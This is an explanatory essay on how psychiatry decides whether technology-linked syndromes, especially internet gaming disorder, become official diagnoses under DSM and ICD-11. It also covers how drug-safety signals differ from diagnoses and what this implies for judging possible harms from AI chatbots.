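# How technology-linked psychiatric syndromes gain recognition, and what this implies for detecting harms from AI

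## How psychiatry admits a diagnosis and how drug safety finds a side effect

New technologies have repeatedly prompted reports of new mental disorders. Clinicians have described compulsive video gaming, patients convinced that they are the unwitting stars of a television show, tics that viewers seemed to pick up from videos, and illness that sufferers blame on electromagnetic fields. Most recently, they have described psychosis (delusions, hallucinations or a similar loss of contact with reality) in people who talk at length with AI chatbots. Each began as a proposed syndrome, meaning a set of symptoms that tend to occur together, whatever their cause. A few such proposals become official diagnoses. Psychiatrists absorb most of the others into existing diagnoses or explain them some other way.

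People who argue over these syndromes tend to conflate whether the condition is a distinct disorder, different enough from known ones to deserve its own name, with whether a product is harming people. A product can cause psychiatric harm without causing a new disorder. For example, prednisone, a steroid prescribed for asthma, arthritis and many other illnesses, brings on psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally raised mood and energy) in some patients, more often at high doses. Doctors know to watch for this, but nobody has needed to invent a prednisone disorder, because psychiatrists know the symptoms well from other patients and already have general diagnoses for psychosis and mood disturbance caused by medication.

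A refusal to recognise a new disorder is therefore no evidence that a product is safe, and an official diagnosis does not prove that the product in its name causes the symptoms. Committees of psychiatrists decide whether to recognise a disorder, while other institutions judge whether a product causes harm, using a different standard of proof. Drug regulators have the longest experience of making that second judgement.

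### The two manuals

American psychiatrists diagnose patients using the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association. Its criteria for each disorder specify which symptoms count, how many a patient must have and for how long. The manual took this form in 1980 with its third edition, DSM-III. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022, and researchers in many other countries also use its criteria to select patients for studies.

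Health services worldwide use the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine. The current edition is ICD-11, though the United States and some other countries still use ICD-10. Maria Oquendo and colleagues, who are planning the next DSM, write in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (2026) that American insurers pay for all care on the basis of ICD codes, but for psychiatric care they also rely on the DSM's descriptions and criteria. A DSM entry therefore has financial value for patients and clinics, apart from its scientific standing.

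Earlier editions of the DSM listed Rett syndrome, a severe developmental condition, in the section on autism. The editors of DSM-5 removed it because geneticists had worked out its cause. Some American insurers then stopped covering treatment for its psychiatric symptoms, as Oquendo and colleagues recount, although nobody doubted that the syndrome was real. A condition's absence from the DSM can therefore affect insurance coverage, but it is a poor guide to whether the condition exists.

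### What a new diagnosis needs

Anyone can propose a change by filling in a structured form with reasons and data, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*. A steering committee of experts then reviews the proposal. If the committee finds the evidence sufficient, it posts the proposal for public comment and then sends a recommendation to the association's Board of Trustees, which makes the final decision. Paul Appelbaum, speaking as the committee's chair, told Psychiatric News that the threshold would be high, partly because stable diagnoses spare clinicians from learning new criteria too often.

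The association set out the details in a guide for proposers, which it updated in 2021. For an entirely new diagnosis there are six requirements. The condition must:

1. meet the manual's general definition of a mental disorder, which centres on some dysfunction in the person, usually with distress or disability;
2. have strong evidence of validity, meaning that the diagnosis picks out something real;
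3. have criteria that clinicians can apply reliably, so that different clinicians agree on who has it;
4. have substantial clinical value, for instance by identifying patients who now go without suitable care;
5. avoid substantial overlap with existing diagnoses, and not make better sense as a subtype of one of them;
6. promise more benefit than harm, counting the healthy people who would receive the label by mistake and any misuse of it in court or in society.

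The first of these is vaguer than it looks. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab complains that the manual's editors leave "dysfunction" undefined, and that in practice it means an everyday sense that something is not working as it should. A technology-linked syndrome is most likely to fail the fifth. If delusions about a new device start, develop and respond to treatment just as other delusions do, there is no separate condition for a new diagnosis to describe.

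Most of the scientific work goes into the second requirement. To meet it, psychiatrists look for validators, which are evidence from outside the symptom list, such as family history or response to treatment. Symptoms alone cannot meet the requirement because the same symptom occurs in many illnesses, as fever does in both malaria and flu. Agreement between clinicians cannot meet it either, since two doctors could agree perfectly on which patients have red hair without having found an illness. The philosopher Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, traces the use of validators to a 1970 paper by Eli Robins and Samuel Guze of Washington University in St. Louis, who wanted to classify illnesses by systematic study instead of doctrine. Kenneth Kendler, a psychiatrist and geneticist, turned their scheme into a list of eight validators in 1980, and the association's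 present list of eleven is based on his.

| When the evidence arises | Validator | What researchers look for | High priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the diagnosis | Familial aggregation | Whether the condition runs in families | Yes |
| | Social, demographic and cultural factors | Which groups develop it | |
| | Environmental risk factors | Which exposures precede it | |
| | Prior psychiatric history | Which earlier disorders patients have had | |
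| At the time of diagnosis | Cognitive, emotional and personality correlates | Shared traits beyond the symptoms | |
| | Biological markers | Differences in blood, brain or genes | Yes |
| | Patterns of comorbidity | Which other disorders accompany it | |
| | Functional impairment | How far, and in what way, it disables people | Yes |
| After the diagnosis | Diagnostic stability | Whether patients keep the same diagnosis later | Yes |
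| | Course of illness | How the condition develops over time | Yes |
| | Response to treatment | Which treatments work | Yes |

Rodríguez Puente observes that the association does not state why it gave priority to six of the eleven validators. The choice matters for syndromes linked to new products. All three validators in the last group need follow-up, and researchers cannot describe the ten-year course of a condition linked to something that went on sale two years ago. Family studies are also slow. Environmental risk factors, the validator that would most naturally cover exposure to a technology, has no priority. A proposer with excellent evidence that a product is making people ill, but no other evidence yet, would therefore have a weak case for a new diagnosis.

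Even abundant evidence may not settle the matter, because validators can conflict. Kendler gave the example of two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One did better on reliability and follow-up findings, while the other, from the ninth edition of the ICD, did better on long-term stability and clustering in families. Someone has to judge which of these advantages should count for more and how much evidence is enough, because the data can't determine either. Rodríguez Puente calls such moments decision points and argues that value judgments at them are legitimate and unavoidable, since the process would never reach a conclusion without them. That seems right, and it means that two competent committees could study the same syndrome and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

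Some of the manual's diagnostic thresholds have rested on judgment. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, explained why a diagnosis of depression required five symptoms by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." DSM-5-TR added prolonged grief disorder in 2022 and required that, for adults, at least a year had passed since the death. Aftab writes that the editors reportedly chose a longer period than the research supported because they feared a public backlash.

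The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a rival method, which starts with no diagnoses and uses statistical procedures to establish whether a set of observations forms a true category or lies along a continuum. The same question applies to any supposed addiction to a technology, because the heaviest users may simply be at the far end of ordinary use. The DSM committees largely passed over Meehl's method. One likely reason, in Rodríguez Puente's account, is that proving a category exists reveals little about its cause, its stability or its usefulness to a clinician.

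### The 2009 guidelines

Kendler played a large part in turning validators into official policy. In 2009 he and several colleagues wrote guidelines for changes to what became DSM-5, and in 2010 the association's president asked him to chair a new Scientific Review Committee to check the evidence for each proposal. He described both in his 2013 history of the committee, where he wrote that earlier editions had come out of "scientifically assisted consensus", in which experts sometimes consulted literature reviews but relied mainly on their own clinical experience. His committee was meant to base its decisions primarily on the evidence.

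Two rules from the guidelines apply directly to new syndromes. The first is that larger changes need stronger evidence. Rewording a criterion needs modest support, while adding a disorder is among the largest changes anyone can request and needs the most. The second is that the case should not rest on the work of a single researcher or research team. This is sensible because new syndromes often start with one clinic whose doctors have named the condition, attract the patients who fit it and design the questionnaire that measures it. Their findings may be sound, but until an independent group has studied the condition, nobody can tell whether those findings reflect the condition itself or the clinic's own practices.

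The precaution takes time, because independent teams need funding and a reason to take an interest, and they usually get both only after the first team's work has attracted attention. A delay of several years is tolerable for a classification that millions of patients will live with. The same process would be far too slow for noticing that a product has begun to hurt people, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

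### Two routes with a lower bar

A condition that falls short can still enter the manual through Section III, which lists conditions for further study. These are not official diagnoses, and the association does not intend clinicians to use them as such. The evidence only has to be good enough to justify more research. Each entry includes draft criteria so that different research groups study the same thing. Internet gaming disorder has been in Section III since 2013.

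However, people can misread what placement in Section III means. The section also contains measuring instruments, including a World Health Organization questionnaire on how well patients function in daily life. Aftab reports that the subcommittee on functioning for the next DSM concluded that this placement had unintentionally given the field the impression that the questionnaire was not ready for routine use. Conversely, journalists and clinicians may mistake a disorder proposed for research in Section III for a recognised illness because it appears in the DSM.

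The other route does not require a disorder. The manual's chapter on "other conditions that may be a focus of clinical attention" covers circumstances that bring people to a clinic or complicate their care but are not illnesses, such as trouble with a partner, homelessness, and uncomplicated bereavement. Someone proposing an addition to this chapter does not have to establish a dysfunction, and can justify the entry by the value of tracking incidence, the number of new cases over a period.

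Self-injury illustrates both routes. In 2022 the association added codes to this chapter for suicidal behaviour and for self-injury without suicidal intent, which clinicians can record whatever else the patient has. A proposed disorder of nonsuicidal self-injury stayed in Section III. Clinicians can therefore count the behaviour now, while researchers still debate whether it is ever a disorder in its own right. A harm that people link to a technology could be given a code in the same way, with far less evidence than a new diagnosis would need. However, the codes would count only the cases that clinicians enter, and would not establish what caused them.

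### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association intends to rebuild the manual that contains all these rules. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers by a strategic committee, chaired by Oquendo, that the association set up in 2024. Under the committee's proposal, a clinician would record four things: a diagnosis; the patient's circumstances, including income, culture, daily functioning and quality of life; any relevant biological findings; and symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. The committee also wants to change "Statistical" in the manual's title to "Scientific".

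The diagnoses would become more flexible. According to Aftab, a clinician with little information could stop at a broad category such as psychosis and add detail later. This would help when a patient arrives in crisis after an unfamiliar experience with a technology, since the doctor could record the psychosis and the circumstances without deciding whether the combination should have its own name. The biological part would start out nearly empty because psychiatry has no validated biological markers outside Alzheimer's disease, as Jonathan Alpert, a vice chair of the committee, acknowledged on the American Psychiatric Association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders*.

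Oquendo and colleagues also want to replace the new edition every decade or so with an online "living document", probably updated every year. They have not set a date for it. Meanwhile, a separate committee continues to judge proposals for DSM-5-TR, and it would still assess any technology-linked disorder proposed today against the six requirements and the eleven validators.

In *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo argue that the committee planning the future DSM has rearranged the manual without asking whether its diagnoses are real. Ghaemi is a psychiatrist who works for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and lectures at Harvard, and Ruffalo is at the University of Central Florida. By their count, researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses. DSM-III contained 292, so they call the other 278 invalid,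 though a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be sound. But their underlying complaint is hard to dismiss. The leaders of DSM-III admitted that most of its entries lacked validation and hoped that reliable definitions would let later researchers sort the good from the bad, yet later editions kept most of the structure.

The committee does not really dispute this. Oquendo and colleagues accept that the manual may not "carve nature at its joints", but answer that nobody yet knows where the joints are and that patients need care in the meantime. They found no solution ready for adoption. This is a reasonable reply to Ghaemi and Ruffalo, who would consider abolishing the DSM, but a weaker one to Aftab, who asks for a much smaller change. He wants the manual to show how well supported each diagnosis is, because it currently presents schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation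 disorder, a far less established diagnosis, as equals. The committee could add this information without first finding better boundaries between disorders.

Others doubt that better validation would fix the DSM. In *The DSM needs more than revision*, Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026) point out that findings about groups of patients predict little about an individual patient, and that adding weak biological and social measures to a diagnosis could make it more complicated without making it more useful. They would keep only broad categories, for administration and a first orientation, and work out the rest of the assessment in conversation with the patient. They also object that the planners interpret rising rates of diagnosis as more illness in individuals, when worsening social conditions or looser use of the labels might explain the rise. Anyone who sees a jump in cases after a new technology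 appears needs to rule out these same explanations before attributing the jump to the technology.

DSM-III did not systematically apply Robins and Guze's method for validating diagnoses, so a newly proposed syndrome must pass a test that was never applied to many established ones. Rejection means that the evidence fell short of today's standard, but the condition may still be as real as some that are already recognized.

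### The other question

Drug safety starts from the product. Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of harms from medicines after they reach the market, when many more people take a drug, and often for longer, than in the trials before its approval. Its basic unit is the signal, which is information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate but is not proof. The harm can be a familiar illness. A regulator who suspects that a drug causes depression needs evidence that depression follows its use in a way that chance and patients' other problems may not explain, but does not need to show that it is a new kind of depression. Signals are also easier to withdraw than diagnoses. A regulator can warn doctors and patients on incomplete evidence and withdraw the warning when better studies arrive, as happened with the stop-smoking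 drug varenicline.

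## Internet gaming disorder and the DSM-5

Internet gaming disorder, which has been in Section III of the DSM since 2013, grew out of an older and broader proposal, internet addiction. That proposal began in 1995, when Ivan Goldberg, a Manhattan psychiatrist, circulated criteria for an invented "Internet Addiction Disorder" to amuse his colleagues. His text, preserved in *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg* (1995), imitated the DSM's wording for drug dependence. A diagnosis required three or more symptoms within the same 12 months. The symptoms included tolerance (needing more time online to get the same satisfaction), withdrawal (agitation or anxiety after stopping) and spending a great deal of time on activities such as buying books about the internet.

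Some readers took it seriously. According to Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997), a surprising number of colleagues replied with confessions, Goldberg set up a support group, and hundreds of self-described addicts came forward. By 1997 McLean Hospital in Massachusetts had a clinic for them. Nobody had counted the addicts, so the clinic's founder, Maressa Hecht Orzack, and others used rates of alcoholism as a rough guide and guessed that 4% of the 20 million Americans then online might be addicted.

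The psychologist Kimberly Young turned the idea into a research programme. *Internet Addiction: Symptoms, Evaluation, and Treatment* (1999), her chapter for clinicians, explains her method. She chose pathological gambling as her model because it involves no drug, and rewrote its criteria as eight yes-or-no questions about the internet. Anyone who answered yes to five counted as addicted, unless a manic episode explained the behaviour better. The threshold of five also came from gambling, which had ten criteria. Young warned that researchers still had to establish whether the questionnaire measured a real condition and helped clinicians. In *Internet Addiction: The Emergence of a New Clinical Disorder* (1998), she had used it to classify 396 people as dependent on the internet and 100 as not dependent. That ratio reflects who took part, so it does not measure how common the problem was.

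Young's case for recognition rested partly on patients like Evelyn, a 48-year-old secretary who used chat rooms compulsively at work. Evelyn asked her employer's assistance programme for help, but the therapist did not accept internet addiction as a legitimate disorder and dismissed her case. A few weeks later the company fired her for time-card fraud. Her problem was real, and a therapist could have treated it without deciding whether internet addiction was a disorder.

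In 2008 the psychiatrist Jerald Block argued in *Issues for DSM-V*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, that internet addiction was common and belonged in the next DSM. He divided it into excessive gaming, sexual preoccupations, and email and text messaging. All three, he wrote, involved excessive use, withdrawal, tolerance and harmful consequences. He cited evidence from South Korea, where ten people had died of heart or lung problems in internet cafés and the government estimated that 210,000 children needed treatment.

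Mind Hacks' *Internet addiction nonsense hits the AJP* (2008) objected that nobody had found anything to distinguish the supposed addiction from using the internet as a tool or for entertainment. Block reported that about 86% of people with internet addiction had some other DSM diagnosis, and that American patients generally sought help only for that other condition. Block concluded that therapists were missing the addiction because they were not looking for it. But the figures would look the same if depression or anxiety came first and caused the long hours online.

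### Why games, and why Section III

The 12 members of the American Psychiatric Association's Substance Use Disorder Workgroup considered internet gaming, along with gambling, shopping, work and exercise. Four of them helped to write *An international consensus for assessing internet gaming disorder* (Nancy Petry, Florian Rehbein and colleagues, 2014), which describes the group's reasoning. The group moved gambling disorder into the DSM's chapter on addictions because it resembled drug addiction in its causes, biology, accompanying disorders and treatment. It then reviewed more than 250 publications on problems with games and the internet. HMP Global Learning Network's *Internet gaming disorder and DSM-5* gives the number as more than 240 and adds that the group visited a hospital in China, where the government had already defined internet gaming as an addiction.

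The group narrowed its focus from internet use to gaming for two reasons. First, gaming had the worst documented consequences, including seizures and deaths after people had played for days without enough food or sleep. Second, the few studies that compared online activities found that excessive gaming differed from heavy use of social media or pornography in how common it was, whom it affected and how much harm it did. These differences are more direct evidence on whether gaming disorder is a distinct condition than the deaths, which are mainly evidence that games can hurt people, since a player can collapse after three days without sleep whether or not he has a disorder.

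The group chose Section III because the research, though extensive, had no common definition of the disorder. Some investigators diagnosed it from one or two symptoms, while others required every symptom on their list.

The DSM-5 entry lists nine criteria. A person must meet at least five within 12 months, and the gaming must cause clinically significant impairment.

| Criterion | What the person reports | Similar criterion in |
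|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Thinking about games through the day, even when not playing | Gambling disorder |
| Withdrawal | Feeling restless, irritable, anxious or sad when cutting down or unable to play | Drug and gambling disorders |
| Tolerance | Needing more time, more exciting games or better equipment for the same excitement | Drug and gambling disorders |
| Loss of control | Wanting to play less and failing | Drug and gambling disorders |
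| Loss of other interests | Giving up hobbies or time with friends | Drug disorders |
| Continuing despite problems | Playing on while knowing that it costs sleep, money or punctuality | Drug disorders |
| Deception | Lying about how much they play | Gambling disorder |
| Escape | Playing to relieve guilt, anxiety or depression | Gambling disorder |
| Serious loss | Risking or losing a relationship, job or education | Gambling disorder |

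Petry and colleagues say the threshold of five is deliberately conservative because, with a low one, clinicians would diagnose people who had suffered no real impairment. They do not claim that anyone had shown five to be correct.

The group took most of the criteria from a 2010 report by Ran Tao and colleagues in Beijing, who had proposed them for internet addiction in general. Petry and colleagues warn other researchers not to apply the gaming criteria to other activities without new evidence. That is good advice, but the group had itself applied criteria for internet addiction to gaming, and each has a counterpart in drug addiction or gambling.

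### Illness or enthusiasm

Petry and colleagues also agreed on a standard question for each criterion. In *Working towards an international consensus on criteria for assessing internet gaming disorder* (2016), Mark Griffiths, Antonius van Rooij and 26 other researchers replied that there was no international consensus. They also disagreed with one another, even about whether problem gaming is an addiction, and could not agree on better wording. But they argued in detail that several of the criteria would count keen players as ill.

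The preoccupation criterion is hard to apply. Petry and colleagues meant it to cover people who think about games excessively throughout the day. Griffiths and colleagues point out that football fans also spend the week discussing the next match, and that planning tactics between sessions is part of playing a complicated game well. A question about preoccupation can also miss severe cases, because someone who plays all day has little time left to think about games when not playing.

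Tolerance works better as a criterion for drugs than for games. A drinker needs more alcohol as his body adapts to it, but a gamer who wants a faster computer may just want to run the latest games. One young man in Griffiths's earlier case studies upgraded his computer 11 times in two years, which could be a sign of addiction or an expensive hobby. Some of the heaviest players already play every hour they can, so they cannot increase their time. They report less satisfaction from the same amount of play, which the standard question about tolerance does not cover.

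Petry and colleagues and their critics agree that a child's fury when a parent disconnects the internet is not withdrawal. Petry and colleagues reserve the term for feelings that arise when someone is trying to stop playing or is unable to start. Some of their critics would add a time limit of about two days and ask whether the feelings go away once play resumes. These changes would make the question more precise, but the answers still might not distinguish a devoted player from one who has lost control. There is a case for keeping the withdrawal criterion, because it identified patients accurately in a study of young adults in Taiwan.

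Whether players lie about their gaming depends heavily on their household. Someone who lives alone has nobody to deceive, and a teenager whose parents despise games has more reason to lie than one whose parents play too. Tao and colleagues found the deception criterion unhelpful in their Chinese patients and recommended dropping it. The American psychologist Douglas Gentile found that it did improve diagnosis, but that playing to escape bad feelings was too common among ordinary players to be a useful criterion. Griffiths and colleagues would keep the escape criterion because most people with the disorder report playing for this reason, and it may explain why they continue. They cite evidence that playing to escape indicates a problem mainly in people whose wellbeing is already low.

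The evidence is better for the criteria covering loss of control and serious loss. In the Taiwanese study, failure to cut back identified the disorder with complete accuracy, though in another study fewer than half of problem players reported it. Of 32 patients in treatment for problem gaming, 31 had risked or lost a relationship or opportunity. Unlike the other criteria, which mostly describe how much someone cares about games, these two describe the problems that bring people to a clinic.

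Five of the nine criteria are disputed (preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal, deception and escape), and meeting any five is enough to reach the threshold. A person could therefore reach it without meeting any of the four that concern lost control, abandoned interests or harm. Only the separate requirement of impairment prevents a diagnosis in such a case, and a survey that only adds up symptoms omits that requirement.

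### How the instrument changes the count

Andrew Przybylski and colleagues showed in 2017 how much this omission matters. They gave a checklist of the nine symptoms to almost 19,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and registered some of their predictions in advance so they could not adjust them to fit the results. An editorial on the study, *Internet Gaming Addiction* (2017), summarises the findings. About 65% of participants reported no symptoms, and 2.4% reported five or more. That share fell to between 0.3% and 1%, depending on the sample, when the researchers also required that gaming caused distress.

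Those who met the full definition played more than other people but did not have measurably worse mental, physical or social health. The editorial concludes that the criteria risk treating normal behaviour as illness. The lack of a measurable health difference counts against the proposed disorder, but with so few cases the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. A later study by Netta Weinstein, Przybylski and Kou Murayama followed 5,777 American adults and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, found no evidence directly linking the disorder to health over time. It probably used the same American sample, so it does not confirm the earlier result fully independently.

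Estimates of how common gaming disorder is depend more on the choice of screening tool than on any other factor researchers have measured. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues, 2021) combined 53 studies of 226,247 people in 17 countries and estimated that 3.05% had the disorder. The estimate fell to 1.96% in the studies with stricter sampling. The choice of screening tool accounted for 77% of the variation between estimates.

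*Problematic Gaming during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) reports a combined rate of problematic gaming of 8% in studies that used the Game Addiction Scale, which predates the DSM-5, and 2% in studies that used the Internet Gaming Disorder Scale. Part of that gap may come from who was surveyed rather than the choice of scale, because the rate was 10% among undergraduates and 2% in the general population.

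Adopting the DSM-5 criteria did not make prevalence estimates consistent. *Global prevalence of internet gaming disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier meta-analyses and found a median rate of 6.48% with tools based on the DSM-5, but 4.50% with the IGDS9-SF, a popular nine-question form that uses the same nine criteria. The comparison is partial, and in one of the meta-analyses the difference could have been due to chance.

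Publication bias may raise the figures further. Longobardi, Mastrokoukou and Badenes-Ribera (2026), in *Prevalence of Internet gaming disorder in young adults*, pooled 93 studies of 149,601 people and estimated an overall prevalence of 6.1%. However, PsyPost's *More than 6% of young adults suffer from internet gaming disorder* notes signs that studies finding high rates were more likely to be published than those finding low rates. A prevalence rate for gaming disorder therefore means little unless the reader knows which questionnaire was used, who answered it, and whether the study assessed distress or impairment.

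### What was missing in 2013, and what is missing now

Petry and Charles O'Brien, who chaired the work group, published a list of what researchers would have to do before gaming disorder could become a full diagnosis. As Griffiths summarises it on OUPblog, they would have to identify the condition's defining features, develop criteria that are reliable and valid across cultures, measure prevalence in representative samples around the world, and investigate causes and biology. They would also have to study how the condition develops without treatment and how best to treat it. By 2026 researchers had worked on all of these, with uneven results.

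Researchers have not settled on the disorder's defining features. King, Chamberlain and Carragher (2020) found that an average of 2.5 new screening tools had been published each year since 2013, and that none was clearly superior. Most tools did emphasize impaired control and impaired functioning, and the dispute over enthusiasm also suggests that these features are important.

Reliability across cultures is better established. Przybylski's team found that the nine symptoms were related to one another in the same way for men and women and across all four countries studied, though all four are rich and Western. The IGDS9-SF now has more translations and validation studies than other scales, according to *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*. But consistent answers do not show that people with high scores are ill.

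Researchers have published many estimates of how common internet gaming disorder is, but they have not agreed on one. There is less evidence on how the disorder progresses over time. In three early follow-up studies, between 50% and 86% of adolescents with gaming problems still had them one to two years later. Up to half had therefore recovered, most of them probably without professional help. Petry and colleagues had said that a condition that often faded quickly might not deserve a diagnosis, and these results vary too much to settle whether gaming disorder is such a condition.

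Treatment research has grown the most. Petry and O'Brien had seen little evidence on how to intervene, but *Treatment of gaming disorder* found 21 controlled trials published between 2007 and 2025. Even an effective treatment would be weak evidence for a new diagnosis, because cognitive behavioural therapy, the usual choice, helps with many conditions.

The biological evidence that internet gaming disorder is an addiction is suggestive at best. The American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) notes that people with the disorder show brain activity similar to that seen in substance addiction. But appetising food and sex produce similar activity too, so the scans may show reward in general rather than addiction.

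In May 2026 the association still listed internet gaming disorder among the conditions that need further research. The only newly proposed revision on its DSM-5-TR page that spring concerned severity ratings for autism. The World Health Organization had meanwhile accepted gaming disorder for ICD-11. Griffiths, who led the 2016 criticism of the DSM-5 criteria, told Live Science that it will "definitely" be a fully recognised disorder in DSM-6. He rejects the present checklist but still believes the illness exists.

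### The same criteria, applied to chatbots

Critics say that researchers copy the criteria for drug addiction, replace the drug with a popular activity and then diagnose people as addicts. This method will almost always find addicts, because anyone who values an activity will think about it, miss it and sometimes neglect other things for it. Goldberg's joke worked for this reason. Young gives the best reply, which is that people can lose control of gambling or eating without taking a drug, so it would be arbitrary to reserve the word addiction for chemicals. Borrowed criteria are also a reasonable place to begin when a problem is new, as long as researchers don't stop there.

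Questionnaires about dependence on AI chatbots have already revived the argument. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux object in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) that studies of "ChatGPT addiction" reuse criteria from substance addiction without good evidence that users suffer serious harm or lose control. Billieux was also one of the 28 authors who criticised the gaming criteria in 2016.

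The objection looks stronger for chatbots than for games when the same criteria are applied to both. A programmer who plans her next chatbot session is preoccupied in the same sense as a carpenter planning how to use a new saw. If she pays for a more capable model, she meets the part of the tolerance question about better equipment. If the service goes down, she may be irritable because she has a deadline. A student may hide his use simply because his school forbids it. Young warned in 1999 that the internet's usefulness at work made addiction to it hard to detect. That usefulness also makes it easy to diagnose addiction by mistake.

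The escape criterion is harder to dismiss. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night may be coping well or may be withdrawing from everyone else, and the standard question does not distinguish between the two. Ala Yankouskaya and colleagues tried to avoid the borrowed criteria in the LLM-D12 (2025), a 12-question scale that they tested on 526 people in Britain. Half the questions measure reliance on a chatbot for decisions and mental work, and the other half measure a tendency to treat it as a companion. Separating them is useful because the two kinds of reliance could lead to different harms. But a high score on either half shows only reliance or attachment. To find out whether that harms the person, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare their sleep, work, relationships and health with those of similar people who use chatbots less.

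## Gaming disorder and the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) made gaming disorder an official diagnosis in 2019, six years after the American Psychiatric Association put its own version in Section III. The WHO began its work in 2014. According to a WHO document in the online library MEDBOX, clinicians, academics, professional groups and WHO collaborating centres had raised concerns about the health effects of excessive use of the internet, computers and smartphones. The WHO then held yearly expert meetings in Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul. The 66 experts, from 25 countries, considered case series and clinicians' own experience as well as published research.

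Gaming disorder appeared in the draft of ICD-11 in 2015 (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, 2025). The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted the new edition on 25 May 2019, and it took effect in January 2022.

### The definition

The ICD-11 text, which the website World Of Taxonomy reproduces, describes a pattern of gaming with three features:

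1. impaired control over gaming, for example over when it starts, how long it lasts and when it stops;
2. increasing priority for gaming, to the point that it comes before other interests and daily activities;
3. continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences.

The pattern must significantly impair an important part of life, such as family, school or work. It must normally have lasted at least 12 months, though a clinician can diagnose the disorder sooner if the symptoms are severe and the patient meets every other requirement.

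The ICD-11 diagnosis requires all three features, whereas the DSM-5 requires any five of nine criteria, so two people with the DSM-5 condition might have only one criterion in common. The WHO also left out tolerance, withdrawal, deception and escape, which critics had said would lead to keen players being wrongly diagnosed. These differences make the ICD-11 diagnosis much narrower. *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that interviewed high-risk adolescents in South Korea and found that 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4% met the ICD-11 criteria. The gap does not show which figure is more accurate, since a stricter rule can also miss people who need help.

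Copies of the ICD-11 text differ on how much harm the diagnosis requires. World Of Taxonomy's copy of the entry for the online variant requires significant impairment. The general entry in CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, a page in a French medical catalogue, accepts marked distress as an alternative. The difference matters for someone who keeps up at work but is very distressed about how much they play.

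The WHO was also criticized for borrowing criteria. Musetti and colleagues point out that ICD-11 defines gaming disorder and gambling disorder in essentially identical terms, without clear justification or earlier research to support this.

### Hazardous gaming

ICD-11 also has a code for gaming that is risky but does not meet the requirements for gaming disorder. The 2026 wording, given in Find-A-Code's *QE22 Hazardous gaming*, covers gaming that "appreciably increases the risk" of physical or mental harm to the player or to others. The risk may come from the hours played, what the player neglects or the circumstances. A parent who plays through the evening while a toddler is unsupervised could qualify. Clinicians may use the code when someone's gaming "warrants attention and advice", according to World Of Taxonomy's *QE22*.

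Medicine already had a similar category for hazardous drinking. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* compares the two and suggests that the gaming category may be particularly important for public health. The gaming category lets a doctor record a problem early without calling the person ill, much as the DSM's chapter on "other conditions" does. However, its wording sets no threshold for an appreciable risk, so two doctors could easily disagree about the same player.

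Neither code records anything about the game. In *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019), Sophia Achab, who runs a behavioural addiction programme at Geneva's university hospital, says she considers the type of game when she assesses a patient. She treats reward systems such as loot boxes, which give players virtual items, as a warning sign. A health ministry that counted ICD-11 codes would learn how many people had a gaming problem, but not whether a particular game or design caused it.

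### Two kinds of mistake

In November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to the WHO asking it to withdraw its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017) reprinted the letter and drew ten commentaries, most of them in favour of the diagnosis. Many of the same scholars replied in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018). They agreed that some people's gaming is linked to serious problems, but disputed whether researchers had shown that the gaming caused the problems or that a new diagnosis would help.

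The critics objected that most studies had surveyed largely healthy people instead of patients. Researchers had based at least 19 publications on a single data set from Singapore schoolchildren, often without saying so, which made one study look like many. Of the dozens of papers on the disorder, the critics knew of only three with openly shared data. Few researchers had registered their plans in advance, so readers could not tell predictions from explanations devised afterwards.

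They also suspected that heavy gaming is often a way of coping with depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or another condition. To test this, they proposed treating the underlying condition first and seeing whether the gaming problem went away. If it usually did, clinicians would have little need for a separate diagnosis.

Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018), answered with a comparison to alcohol. People may start drinking to relieve depression and become dependent. The dependence then needs its own treatment, and the depression may lift once the drinking stops. Until 1980 the DSM treated alcohol and drug problems as secondary to other disorders, a view psychiatrists later abandoned. The comparison shows that a way of coping can become a disorder, but not that gaming does. Neither side cited a trial of the test that van Rooij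 and colleagues had proposed.

The critics' argument that the WHO had singled out games was weaker, because ICD-11 also added compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, though not as an addiction, and gambling disorder was already an accepted diagnosis. The critics said that people can overdo almost anything, and counted 229 articles on food addiction in a psychology database against 149 on video game addiction.

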